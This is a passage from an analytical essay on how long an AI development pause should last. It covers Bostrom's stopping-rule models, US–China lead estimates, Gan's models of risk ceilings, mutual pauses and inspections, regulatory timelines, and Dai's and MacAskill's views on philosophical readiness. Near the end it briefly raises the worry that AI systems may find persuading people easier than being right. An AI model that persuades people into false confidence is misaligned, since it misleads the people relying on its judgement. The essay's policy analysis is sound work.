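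Jones admits that he made up the 1% and 2% figures. Nothing in his model makes AI safer over time, so people can use it to decide when to stop but not how long to pause. It is still useful to compare with Bostrom's. In the 4.5-year example, even unlimited wealth would be worth no more than a one in seven risk of extinction. The same people may accept a far larger risk for much longer lives, because they would then be risking life to gain more life. Jones also finds this when he assumes that AI reduces deaths from other causes. High risks are acceptable in Bostrom's model mostly because of its medical assumptions, rather than any general belief that AI will make people prosperous.

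### Present people or future people

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. On an impersonal view, people who could live later also count. Extinction is then far worse than the deaths of eight billion people, because it also prevents every later generation from existing.

One of the best-known arguments for putting safety ahead of speed comes from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003). Bostrom accepted that every year of delay in settling space means a huge number of happy lives are never lived, but he concluded that utilitarians should try to make technological development as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1% of the future. By his calculation, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay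 of more than ten million years.

That is how much delay a safer launch could be worth, but it doesn't mean that anyone should wait that long, because humanity could die out for some other reason first. On the impersonal view, the background hazard *m* no longer includes ordinary deaths, which don't cause extinction, but it still includes nuclear war, engineered pandemics and anything else that could. Suppose these add up to a 0.1% chance of extinction a year. In the first example, where the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is then about 38 years and the risk at launch is 0.9%. If the background hazard is ten times smaller, at 0.01%, the best wait rises only to about 59 years, because by then there is so little launch risk left to remove.

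The choice between the two views therefore changes the answer from nine years to several decades. People can also hold a view between the two. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader recalculated Bostrom's results for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20%, falling by 10% a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. Those people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

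Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticizes the person-affecting calculation more broadly. He notes that many people alive today care about what happens after they die, so leaving out future generations also leaves out what present people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but his guess seems fair. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

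Bostrom replied to similar complaints that he does not fully endorse the person-affecting view and wanted to work out what follows from one part of a more complicated morality. A critic pointed out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries, which would make no sense if they cared only about people already alive. Bostrom answered that governments spend far less on this than on services for today's voters, and that they come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. Both are right about how governments behave, which suggests that the public's answer lies somewhere between the two models.

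Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. The comparison works for a patient who chooses the operation, but a launch would expose everyone to the risk at once, including healthy people who had refused and children too young to be asked.

### When everyone dies together

The reader who recalculated Bostrom's results also objected to how the model adds up deaths. In a footnote, Bostrom says that *P* can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second plan monstrous, but the first is arguably worse, because the second leaves survivors who can have children and rebuild.

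Bostrom answered that 97% is the risk at which life expectancy breaks even, not a risk he considers acceptable. He also sees a moral difference between killing people by lottery and letting technology advance. This is a reasonable defence of the simplest model, but the objection also applies to the more careful ones. In those models, the best choice is often to launch at a risk of about 20%, which carries the same expected deaths as killing 1.6 billion people. Readers who would never agree to kill that many people need a reason to accept the gamble.

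The model also treats death as the worst possible result. Some readers worried about worse outcomes, such as a system that lets a few powerful people enslave everyone else permanently. The rule is easy to adjust for this. If failure is as much worse than death as success is better than death, the acceptable launch risk halves. In the first example, it falls from 19% to just under 10%, and the best wait grows from nine years to almost 16.

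### Guesses, and rules that need fewer of them

Nobody knows *P* or *r*. The starting risk is a matter of opinion, as the survey cited by Scher and colleagues shows, and nobody can measure how fast research reduces the danger of a system that does not exist. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that automated research could make *r* large for failures that people know how to test. Lindsey's report that alignment training often generalises poorly is a reason to expect a smaller *r* for superintelligence. If research cannot remove some of the danger, *P* will eventually stop falling, and waiting longer will achieve nothing.

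Faster safety research makes the launch safer and brings people who disagree about the danger closer to agreeing on a date. Suppose two people agree that the risk falls by 10% a year, but one puts the starting risk at 10% and the other at 90%. The first should launch now and the second should wait almost 15 years. If the risk halves every year instead, the first should wait about 1.5 years and the second about 4.7 years.

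Some people would refuse to launch until the risk is below a fixed limit, without weighing costs and benefits. Scher and colleagues imply such a limit when they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies a halt. Aviation regulators also set fixed limits, and they don't relax them to spare passengers a delay. The next table compares fixed limits of 10% and 1% with the stopping rule, always starting from a launch risk of 50%. The last column assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes.

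| Yearly fall in launch risk | Stopping rule, counting people alive now | Wait until risk is 10% | Wait until risk is 1% | Stopping rule, counting future people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | 160 years | 389 years | 170 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 15 years | 37 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 3.8 years | 2.3 years | 5.6 years | 8.4 years |

The rules disagree most when safety research is slow. If the risk falls by 1% a year, people who count only those alive now should launch at once, while people who insist on a risk of no more than 1% should wait almost four centuries. If the risk halves every year, all four rules give a wait of between two and nine years. So a government that can't settle the moral question could make it matter much less by speeding up safety research.

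A fixed limit needs no estimate of *m* and no view about future generations, although whoever chooses the number has usually made some judgement about both. It protects people from a decision-maker who is too willing to risk their lives. But it doesn't account for people who die while they wait, and if research stalls when the risk is just above the limit, it becomes a permanent ban. It can also be too lax. If the risk is halving every year, people who launch as soon as it reaches 10% could have made the launch about three times safer by waiting another 18 months.

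A government could combine the two by refusing any launch with a risk above 10% and then waiting until the stopping rule is also satisfied. The limit would set the length of the pause if safety research was slow. If research was fast, the pause would last longer than the limit required, because the reduction in risk from each extra month would still outweigh the harm of waiting.

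## Whether the time needed fits the time rivals allow

The stopping rule gives the best wait only if nobody else can launch first. A government with a rival close behind can't pause for longer than the rival would take to overtake it. Most writers on this question treat the United States as the leader and China as its closest rival.

### How far ahead the leader is

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that America led China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies owe much of their progress to American ones. They use algorithms that American researchers discovered, and they distil American models, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger ones. During a halt, they would gradually run out of things to copy.

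Most test results support a lead of that size. On a capability index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged China's DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. Epoch AI found a smaller gap of four months since January 2026 for the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which include DeepSeek V4 Pro.

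The gap looked much smaller in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 seven days after GPT-5.6 Sol came out. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3's benchmark results, taken at face value, put it level with the American frontier, but disputed that reading. British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI (2026)). A model can therefore match its rivals on popular benchmarks and still lag in an ability that makes people want a pause.

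China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between US and Chinese models at about 3%, the lowest on record. That percentage is hard to convert into months, because a model that scores 94 out of 100 might need two months or ten to catch up with one that scores 97. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported the opposite trend, saying that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

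These comparisons mostly cover released models, so the lead may be longer with unreleased American models included. It may also be less secure, because a rival that steals a model catches up immediately, and the AI Futures Project warns that American companies are far from able to keep out a hostile government's hackers.

The current gap between American and Chinese AI matters less to a decision about pausing than how that gap would change during a pause. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate the capabilities that China develops with its own chips, researchers and data from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. A pause would reduce what China gets from the United States but not what it develops itself.

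### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this distinction into a formula. Suppose the follower's own research advances at speed *a*, and copying closes a fraction *δ* of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts when the gap is *G*, the follower catches up after

*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

months. For example, take a follower that is six months behind, keeps pace with the leader, and gets 80% of its progress from copying. Just after the leader halts, the follower still moves at full speed. When the gap has halved, copying is half as fast, so the follower moves at 60% of its original speed. By the end it has only its own research, at 20%. The whole chase takes about 12 months.

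Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from copying. Gan works backwards from the AI Futures Project's estimates. For a follower to take 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, copying would have to supply 94% of the follower's progress if the lead is four months, 80% if it is six, and 58% if it is eight. If copying supplied none, a six-month lead would allow a pause of only six months.

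With a copying share between 58% and 80%, catching up takes 1.5 to two times as long as the lead. A four-month lead would allow a pause of six to eight months, and a nine-month lead would allow 13 to 18 months. About a year is a reasonable middle estimate, but it could easily be wrong by half a year either way.

Some indirect evidence suggests that Chinese companies would struggle on their own. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in one year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. But companies with few chips learn to use them efficiently, as DeepSeek did when it came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute.

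### A risk ceiling and a deadline

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models whether a year is enough. It covers the takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, a frontier company at full speed devotes 50% of its computing power to making its AI more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

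Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*. What researchers learn this month also protects every later model, so the stock keeps its value. The monthly hazard is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

so adding about 0.69 to *S* halves both kinds of hazard.

The first of a regulator's two promises is a risk ceiling, which keeps the hazard of catastrophe below a fixed limit every month. Gan sets the limit at 4.9% a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. At full speed, the companies would exceed this limit after 13 months. By the end of the takeoff period, the hazard would be high enough to give about a 70% chance of catastrophe within a month if it stayed at that level.

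The second promise is a development deadline. Each level of capability must arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed, because otherwise the rival could overtake along the way. The takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed, so it can last at most 30 months under this deadline.

Whether a regulator can keep both promises comes down to a short calculation:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
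2. Dividing a hazard by 57 takes about 5.8 halvings, since 2^5.8 is roughly 57.
3. If a company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes. All 5.8 would take about 17 months.
4. Seventeen months fits within 30. But if safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, even 30 months of nothing else would be too short.

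No plan can work below that last figure, and a workable plan needs somewhat more because the company also has to develop the AI. In Gan's plan, the company spends the first 12 months on safety research alone, then follows the full-speed development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so research that would have taken half of it takes only an eighth, and the rest can still go to safety work. This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Nobody has shown whether any plan works between 0.57 and 0.69.

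At a productivity of 0.69, Gan's plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first 30 months. The percentage is small only because AI services grow so fast in the model that the first two years supply about 7% of the five-year total. A company could hardly survive 30 months without customers unless a government funded it.

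If safety research is as productive as assumed, the company can reach the same 8% risk with a smaller loss to customers. It spends 7.5 months on safety alone and then divides its computing power among all three uses, and customers lose about 4% of the five-year value. Better evidence that safety research is this productive would therefore justify a shorter pause with a smaller loss.

### One group's judgements

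The model's main inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, including an 18-month takeoff period, a 75% risk at full speed, and a fall in that risk to 40% under strict regulation. The group offered these as an example and said it was highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. Gan gets his figure for safety productivity by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would produce that whole fall. The model's result that a year can achieve a lot therefore follows partly from this assumption.

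That guess is optimistic. Halving the danger every 2.9 months means removing about 94% of it each year. If each halving took a year, the 5.8 halvings would take 5.8 years. If research cut the danger by only 10% a year, they would take 38 years. Both periods are longer than any lead that people have measured.

The next table shows the same calculation for stricter ceilings and different amounts of delay. Gan assumes a productivity of 1. The 3% row matches the AI Futures Project's example of 1% a month for each of three companies.

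| Monthly ceiling for all companies | Halvings needed | Months of pure safety work | Lowest productivity if rivals allow 6 months | If they allow 12 months | If they allow 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | 5.8 | 17 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 3% | 6.6 | 19 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 1% | 8.1 | 24 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 0.1% | 11.5 | 34 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.80 |

A ceiling 49 times stricter only doubles the safety work, because each halving of the danger takes as much work as the one before. The productivity of safety research matters much more. If a regulator kept the 4.9% ceiling and slowed development whenever the hazard reached it, the delay would be 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter.

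People who think AI is less dangerous will think less time is needed. In surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, median estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from 5% to 10%. At 10%, with the same ceiling and the same productivity, the final model's risk would have to be halved about twice, which would take about six months of safety work. A four-month lead might be enough for that.

The model also assumes that early safety knowledge remains fully useful for later AI models. If half of that knowledge became useless by the end of the takeoff period, Gan's plan would need about 2.2 times the minimum productivity instead of 1.2 times. Such a loss is quite likely, given Lindsey's finding that alignment training often generalises poorly.

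How much safety knowledge is lost would also affect when to pause. If knowledge keeps its value, a 12-month pause works best at the very start of the takeoff period, where it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If half the knowledge is lost and safety research becomes three times as productive with stronger models, the best start is about nine months in, but waiting until then lowers the risk only slightly, from 30% with an immediate pause to 27%. From about 16 months in, starting a pause with safety research at its usual 5% adds risk, because the company already has a very dangerous model and little of the danger lies ahead.

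### Pausing alone and pausing together

*Agreements Have a Clock* also includes the risk that the rival's own AI causes a catastrophe. The next table gives the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world when the pausing countries continue their safety research.

| What the two countries do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% |
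| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |
| Both pause for 48 months | 1.5% |

Whether the rival joins makes little difference for the first year. After 12 months, a leader pausing alone has to restart or lose its lead, while two countries pausing together can wait two or three years in total. Most of the benefit comes by the end of the second year.

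These figures assume that the first country to finish the takeoff period also ends the danger from the other country's AI, perhaps by using its own AI for defence. Without that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause still leaves a 79% risk, because the follower has to get through its own takeoff period with weaker safety research. A slower takeoff also makes the pauses less effective. If takeoff took 36 months at full speed, a 24-month mutual pause would leave a 26% risk and a 36-month pause would leave 10%.

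Slowing one country can raise the total risk. In Gan's simulations with a rival racing, a monthly risk ceiling on the leader raises the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, and a lag on the models used for research raises it to 87%. Both rules delay the leader most near the end, so the follower nearly catches up and two very dangerous AI programmes run at the same time. A fixed limit on computing power, with 5% for capability research and 25% for safety, spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the risk to 41%.

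### Why a mutual pause gets harder to keep

A mutual pause is still a prisoner's dilemma, since either country could gain the lead by secretly continuing. The agreement therefore depends on how much time the honest country has to discover the cheating and restart its own development.

The time a country would need to catch up by cheating shrinks as the pause goes on. If both countries keep buying chips, a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed. In Gan's main example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two.

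Gan then asks whether inspections could deter both countries from cheating. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the pause, 1.0 for an open race and 3.2 for cheating without being caught in time. If the other country catches the cheating in time, an open race follows. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

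Inspectors with less time have to work harder to reach that 32%, which takes more money and effort. Neither country will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At the costs Gan assumes, spending reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the response time has fallen to 6.9 months. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough inspections.

A 36-month pause would therefore break down a little over halfway through. A 24-month pause is more likely to last, because the agreement could be sustained until a cheat no longer had time to catch up before the scheduled restart, at about month 17. On these numbers, about 26 months is the longest a pause could run without a period in which the agreement can no longer be sustained but a cheat could still catch up. Extending the pause from 26 to 36 months would reduce the risk by less than five percentage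 points, so a fixed term of about two years looks better.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspections for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. In the example, countries see a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race. If they saw the 80% risk from the table above, the leader would at first be too afraid of a race to restart development after catching a cheat, so its threat to restart would not be credible. An agreement would then hold only from about month six to month ten. With a 32% chance of getting caught, a determined cheat would succeed about two times in three. Catching nine cheats in ten would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for in this example.

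The closer its rivals are, the less time the United States has for a pause. If China had as much computing power as the United States and was six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be affordable at the assumed cost of inspections. So if *China Daily* is closer to the truth than CAISI, the United States could pause alone only briefly, and a shared pause would need much cheaper or better inspections from the first day.

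### What could lengthen the time

To pause alone for longer, a leader has to slow its rival down. In Gan's simulations, the follower catches up in 12 months. Halving the growth of its research capacity, roughly what tighter chip controls might do, extends that to 13.3 months, while halving the rate of copying extends it to 14.9. That supports tilmanr and Schaeffer's view that distillation deserves particular attention, since it probably contributes a lot to Chinese models and is relatively easy to fix. The AI Futures Project adds that slowing American companies would give Chinese ones less to copy or steal. If American companies used the time to improve their security, they might even have a larger lead when AI became most dangerous.

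These measures add months. To gain years, a leader needs its rival to stop too, and the AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could buy years or even decades. Several terms would help it last:

- **Limits on new chips.** The response time shrinks because computing power grows. If it doubled every three months instead of every six, Gan's agreement would last 10.9 months instead of 18.9. If neither side could add any, the response time would stay at 12 months. Chip limits like those in the MIRI treaty would therefore make cheating slower as well as easier to detect.
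- **Cheaper inspections.** Halving their cost would keep the agreement affordable for 31.8 months, by which time a cheat could no longer catch up before a 36-month pause ended. Doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start.
- **A quick restart.** If the honest country needed one month to resume development, the agreement would last 14.8 months. If it needed two, it would last 10.9.
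- **Shared safety research.** If both countries did as much safety research as the leader, and could verify it, the pause would be worth more to each of them and would last 25.5 months.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly limited the country's centrifuges and uranium so that it would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb. An AI treaty could set a minimum response time in the same way and tighten its chip limits whenever better algorithms shortened that time.

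The AI Futures Project wants governments to prepare by developing hardware that can confirm what chips are doing, including network taps and equipment that lets a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. It also wants them to keep large numbers of chips from ending up outside any future monitoring. Without such tools, countries that needed a pause quickly might have to switch off most of their AI chips. A long agreement would also build up an overhang of unused computing power.

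This also makes Lifland's plan to pause first and negotiate afterwards look riskier, because the leader's response time shrinks while it pauses alone. In Gan's main example, the leader starts with 12 months of response time and must have at least 6.9 left when an agreement begins. It would therefore have about five months to reach a deal, or about eight and a half if inspections cost half as much.

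## How fast society becomes readier, and what that does to the length

If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, it could achieve a lot in the year or two that rivals might allow. But readiness also includes institutions, coordination and collective judgement, which may improve more slowly. If a safe launch depends on all four, a pause has to last until the slowest is ready.

### Laws and institutions

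The European Union's AI Act shows how long a large new system of rules can take. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and the EU published the final text in July 2024. Rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier AI, began to apply in August 2025. The Act should take full effect in August 2028, about seven years after the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

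Legislators spent some of that time keeping up with the technology, work that a pause would have spared them. The Commission wrote its proposal before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations.

The rest of the delay had more ordinary causes. Companies need technical standards that tell them how to comply, and the Commission asked two European standards bodies for these in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard. Partly because the standards were late, legislators amended the Act in 2026 and pushed its full effect back by a year. Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and concludes that Brussels only gave itself more time. The Commission has not yet requested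 any standards for general-purpose models.

California was faster. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law*, traces the state's law back to a stricter bill from February 2024, which would have made developers test their most powerful models before release. The governor vetoed that bill in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, entered the legislature on January 7, 2025, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB53* (2025), and took effect on January 1, 2026, just under a year after it was introduced and just under two years after the first bill.

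California saved time partly by requiring less of developers. Under SB 53, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and they may not retaliate against whistleblowers. The state can fine a company that breaks these rules, but the law gives it no power to block the release of a dangerous model.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei complained that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses. He worried that even the measures governments were starting to take were at least a year behind the technology. Taken literally, this implies that a one-year pause would let policy catch up, but AI would pull ahead again when development resumed unless institutions had also become faster. SB 53 makes a small start on this by requiring a state agency to recommend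 updates every year, though legislators still have to pass them.

A pause could also remove some of the pressure to act. Amodei writes that policymakers became unusually open to regulation in 2026 because the evidence of AI's power and dangers had become undeniable, citing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview as the main example. If politicians respond mostly to new capabilities, a pause may slow regulation too. But regulators would also find it easier to write good rules for models that had stopped changing. Amodei admits that rules written before a danger is visible often miss it, and says that in Anthropic's own voluntary framework, requirements that matter very little can end up taking 95% of the effort.

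Governments move much faster when they already have the power they need. In 2026, American officials used existing export control powers to take two Anthropic models out of service. If Congress created a regulator now and let it stop training runs, a later pause could be a year or more shorter because the law would already be in place.

### Agreement between rivals

Coordination between the United States and China has improved recently, but from a low level. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' September meeting. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported that they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. The summit produced no major breakthroughs.

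In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this will work. President Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In two years, the countries have extended that principle to other major military decisions but have not added a way to check compliance.

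A channel for reporting incidents would still be useful in a pause, since each government could use it to ask about suspicious activity before assuming the other was cheating. But a treaty also needs inspectors, and inspections take longer to negotiate. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came about 20 months after an interim agreement, even though international inspectors had decades of experience with nuclear sites. In Gan's main example, a leader that paused first would have about five months to reach a deal. At the pace of the Iran talks, it would have to restart development long before the negotiators finished.

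### Philosophical and strategic judgement

Wei Dai thinks a pause may need to last for decades, and he is mainly worried about judgement. He lists several problems that people might have to solve even if AI systems do as they are told. Treating AI systems well may require an understanding of consciousness. AI may naturally concentrate power in a few hands, and there may be no good way to prevent it. Protecting people from very persuasive AI may require progress in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy works and how to tell good philosophical answers from bad ones. He expects this progress to take at least several decades, judging by how slowly similar fields have moved.

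No one measures progress in philosophy, so this is a guess, but it is fairly clear that few people are working on the problems. Dai published a list of philosophical problems in AI alignment and heard from philosophers who found it helpful, but six years later he knew of no concrete results. He could name only one professional philosopher working in alignment or closely with alignment researchers, Amanda Askell of Anthropic. He compares this to building a particle collider with engineers and no physicists. Carlsmith now works at Anthropic too, so Dai's count may be out of date, but it is still tiny for companies together worth trillions of dollars.

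So few people work on these problems that a pause might speed up progress at first, since a government could hire a hundred philosophers in a year. But they might not agree on anything. Philosophers have argued about what makes an act right for more than two thousand years, and people who have read the same arguments still reach opposite conclusions. Dai also fears that people hired to solve such problems may become too attached to their own solutions. They might then assure everyone that a pause was unnecessary.

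How much of this must be finished before a launch depends on what the pause is for. Countries passed laws against cruelty to animals without a theory of consciousness, and they could probably agree on provisional rules for AI systems the same way. Dai's standard is higher because he wants to avoid losing most of the future's potential value, while Scher and colleagues want to prevent extinction. Someone with their aim could end a pause with many of Dai's problems still unsolved, although he argues that philosophical difficulties also make alignment harder.

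Strategic judgement may be more urgent. Dai uses "strategy" to mean decisions at the highest level, such as whether to pause and what to do with the time, and he thinks people are terrible at them. Nobody gets much practice at deciding how a whole civilisation should handle a new technology, and the results may take decades to appear. Governments could still get better at some parts of strategy, for example by writing down forecasts of how a policy will work and checking them later.

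### Making people more capable

Some pause advocates hope to make people more intelligent, mainly by selecting or editing embryos. In embryo selection, doctors use DNA to estimate which of several embryos is likely to become the most intelligent adult, and the parents choose that one. Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly. Other proposals, such as drugs, gene therapy and brain implants, are for adults. These would work sooner, but nobody has yet shown that any of them produces a large and lasting improvement in reasoning.

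Embryo methods would take about 25 years to produce trained researchers, even if they were ready today. If scientists first needed ten years to develop a safe method, the total would be about 35 years. A second generation, designed with the help of the first, would take about another 25. More money could shorten the development stage, but the children would still take as long to grow up.

The law is another obstacle, since many countries forbid creating babies from edited embryos. Barnett lists these restrictions among the moratoria that may never end. If a long pause relied on this form of enhancement, governments would have to lift those restrictions while keeping the pause on AI in place. The public would also have to accept a major change to human reproduction, which may be no easier than agreeing on AI.

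### Whether each extra year is worth more than the last

In the stopping-rule examples, research cuts the launch risk by a constant percentage each year, so the first year of a pause does the most good and each later year does less than the one before. Dai gives three reasons why the value of extra time may instead rise, at least for a while, in which case a short pause would achieve little and a long one a great deal.

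His first reason is that people may have to solve several problems, and failing at any one of them could ruin the result. He illustrates it with a formula. Let *x* be the length of the pause in years, and let the chance of solving one problem be

*f*(*x*) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10).

With no pause, the chance of solving the problem is 50%. Every ten years of pause halves the chance of failure, from 50% to 25% and then to 12.5%. If there are four such problems and their outcomes are independent, the chance of solving all four is *f*(*x*)^4, where *f*(*x*) is the chance of solving one after a pause of length *x*.

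| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Gain over the last decade | Chance of solving all four | Gain over the last decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | | 6% | |
| 10 years | 75% | 25 points | 32% | 25 points |
| 20 years | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 59% | 27 points |
| 30 years | 94% | 6 points | 77% | 19 points |
| 40 years | 97% | 3 points | 88% | 11 points |

With one problem to solve, each decade achieves half as much as the one before, but the second decade achieves slightly more than the first if there are four, because progress on one problem helps little until the other three are likely to be solved too.

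A short pause helps little in this example. One year raises the chance of solving all four problems from 6.3% to 8.1%, and two years raise it to 10.2%. The gain from each added year peaks about ten years in, at almost three percentage points. It then shrinks because the chance of success can't exceed 100%, so even Dai's example doesn't support waiting forever.

The best length for a pause depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose failing at any of the problems is as bad as a failed launch, and people lose 2.5% a year by waiting, as in Bostrom's model. The stopping rule then gives a pause of about nine years for one problem and 26 years for four. The chance of success at launch is a little over 70% in both cases.

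However, this result depends on the number of problems and the initial chance of solving each one. With four problems, the gain from each extra year grows only while the chance of solving each problem is below 75%. If that chance starts at 90%, the gain shrinks from the first year. When each problem starts at 50%, the gain also shrinks from the first year if there are two problems, but grows for 20 years if there are eight.

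The problems may not be independent either. If a better understanding of how to do philosophy helped with all four, people would tend to solve them together, and the curve would look more like the one for a single problem. Partial failures would have a similar effect. If each unsolved problem removed a quarter of the future's value, instead of nearly all of it, the expected value would follow the single-problem curve exactly. Dai's first reason therefore applies best to problems that are hard, independent and each able to destroy nearly all of the future's value.

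His second reason is human enhancement. Each new generation of enhanced researchers could make progress faster, so a year of pause could suddenly become more valuable when they started work. But they may arrive too late to matter much. In the example, the chance of solving all four problems reaches 69% after 25 years. If the chance of failure halved only every 30 years, the chance of success would be only 27% by then, and faster researchers would have much more left to do. Enhancement is therefore a better argument for a long pause if the problems are extremely hard.

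The third is that society might cross a threshold beyond which people understand enough to make good decisions about AI, such as insisting that development stay paused until the overall risk is acceptable. The last step toward that threshold would be worth far more than the earlier ones. Such a threshold is plausible, since a government that knows when to stop and restart development can correct many of its other mistakes. But nobody can say where the threshold is, or how they would know they had crossed it, so it's hard to plan the length of a pause around it.

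The philosopher William MacAskill, who discussed the question with Dai, supports slowing AI down but expects each extra month to be worth less than the last. He thinks most research follows this pattern, that there is a limit to how much people can achieve, and that short delays have the special benefit of keeping people from being taken by surprise. If AI starts rapidly improving itself through better software, he thinks stretching that period from six months to a year would be worth at least as much as stretching it from ten years to 20, and would be far easier to achieve.

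Dai's formula gives a very different answer. Extending a pause from six months to one year adds about one percentage point to the chance of solving all four problems, while extending it from ten years to 20 adds 27. The number of problems is not the main reason for this gap. Even with a single problem, where the returns fall from the start, the first extension adds less than two points and the second adds 12.5. The two men disagree more about the speed of progress than about the shape of the curve. Dai's example assumes that halving the chance of failure on each problem takes ten years. If it took one year, a one-year pause would raise the chance of solving all four from 6% to 32%, and a three-year pause would raise it to 77%.

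### Whether AI can do the thinking faster

MacAskill and Davidson both think AI itself might speed up progress that much. MacAskill suggests training AI systems specifically to work on these problems and setting up the tools in advance, so that they could start months earlier. He also wants the most important decision-makers to take the results seriously. For the kinds of problem Dai lists, Davidson tentatively estimates that a pause could do ten times as much good if it came once AI could help significantly. He would choose an international pause in two years over one now.

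In the four-problem example, a two-year pause at the original pace raises the chance of success by about four percentage points. If AI speeds up progress tenfold, the same pause raises it by 52 points.

Davidson expects AI to speed up philosophy and strategy less than mathematics and coding, but more than science. Philosophers don't have to wait for experiments, as scientists often do. A drug trial may take years however clever its designers are, but an AI system could read and answer every published argument about consciousness in a few days. Dai has accepted that Davidson's view is plausible.

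Dai's main objection is that fast thinking may not be good thinking. He argues that AI may be worse at philosophy and long-term strategy than at science because training it requires either a huge number of good examples or a quick, easy way to check answers. Developers can check a program by running it and a scientific prediction by testing it in a laboratory. They have no similar test for a theory of ethics, and the results of a grand strategy may not appear for decades.

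People would therefore have to judge the answers themselves, and Dai doubts that they could. He describes a philosophical debate as a tree in which every argument has replies, and every reply has further replies. If each point has five replies, there are more than 3,000 at the fifth level. AI could extend the tree much faster than people can read it. Someone would still need good judgement to decide which branches matter, and philosophers already disagree about that. Persuading readers might also be easier for an AI system than being right. In that case, more AI help could slow progress by making people confident in bad ideas.

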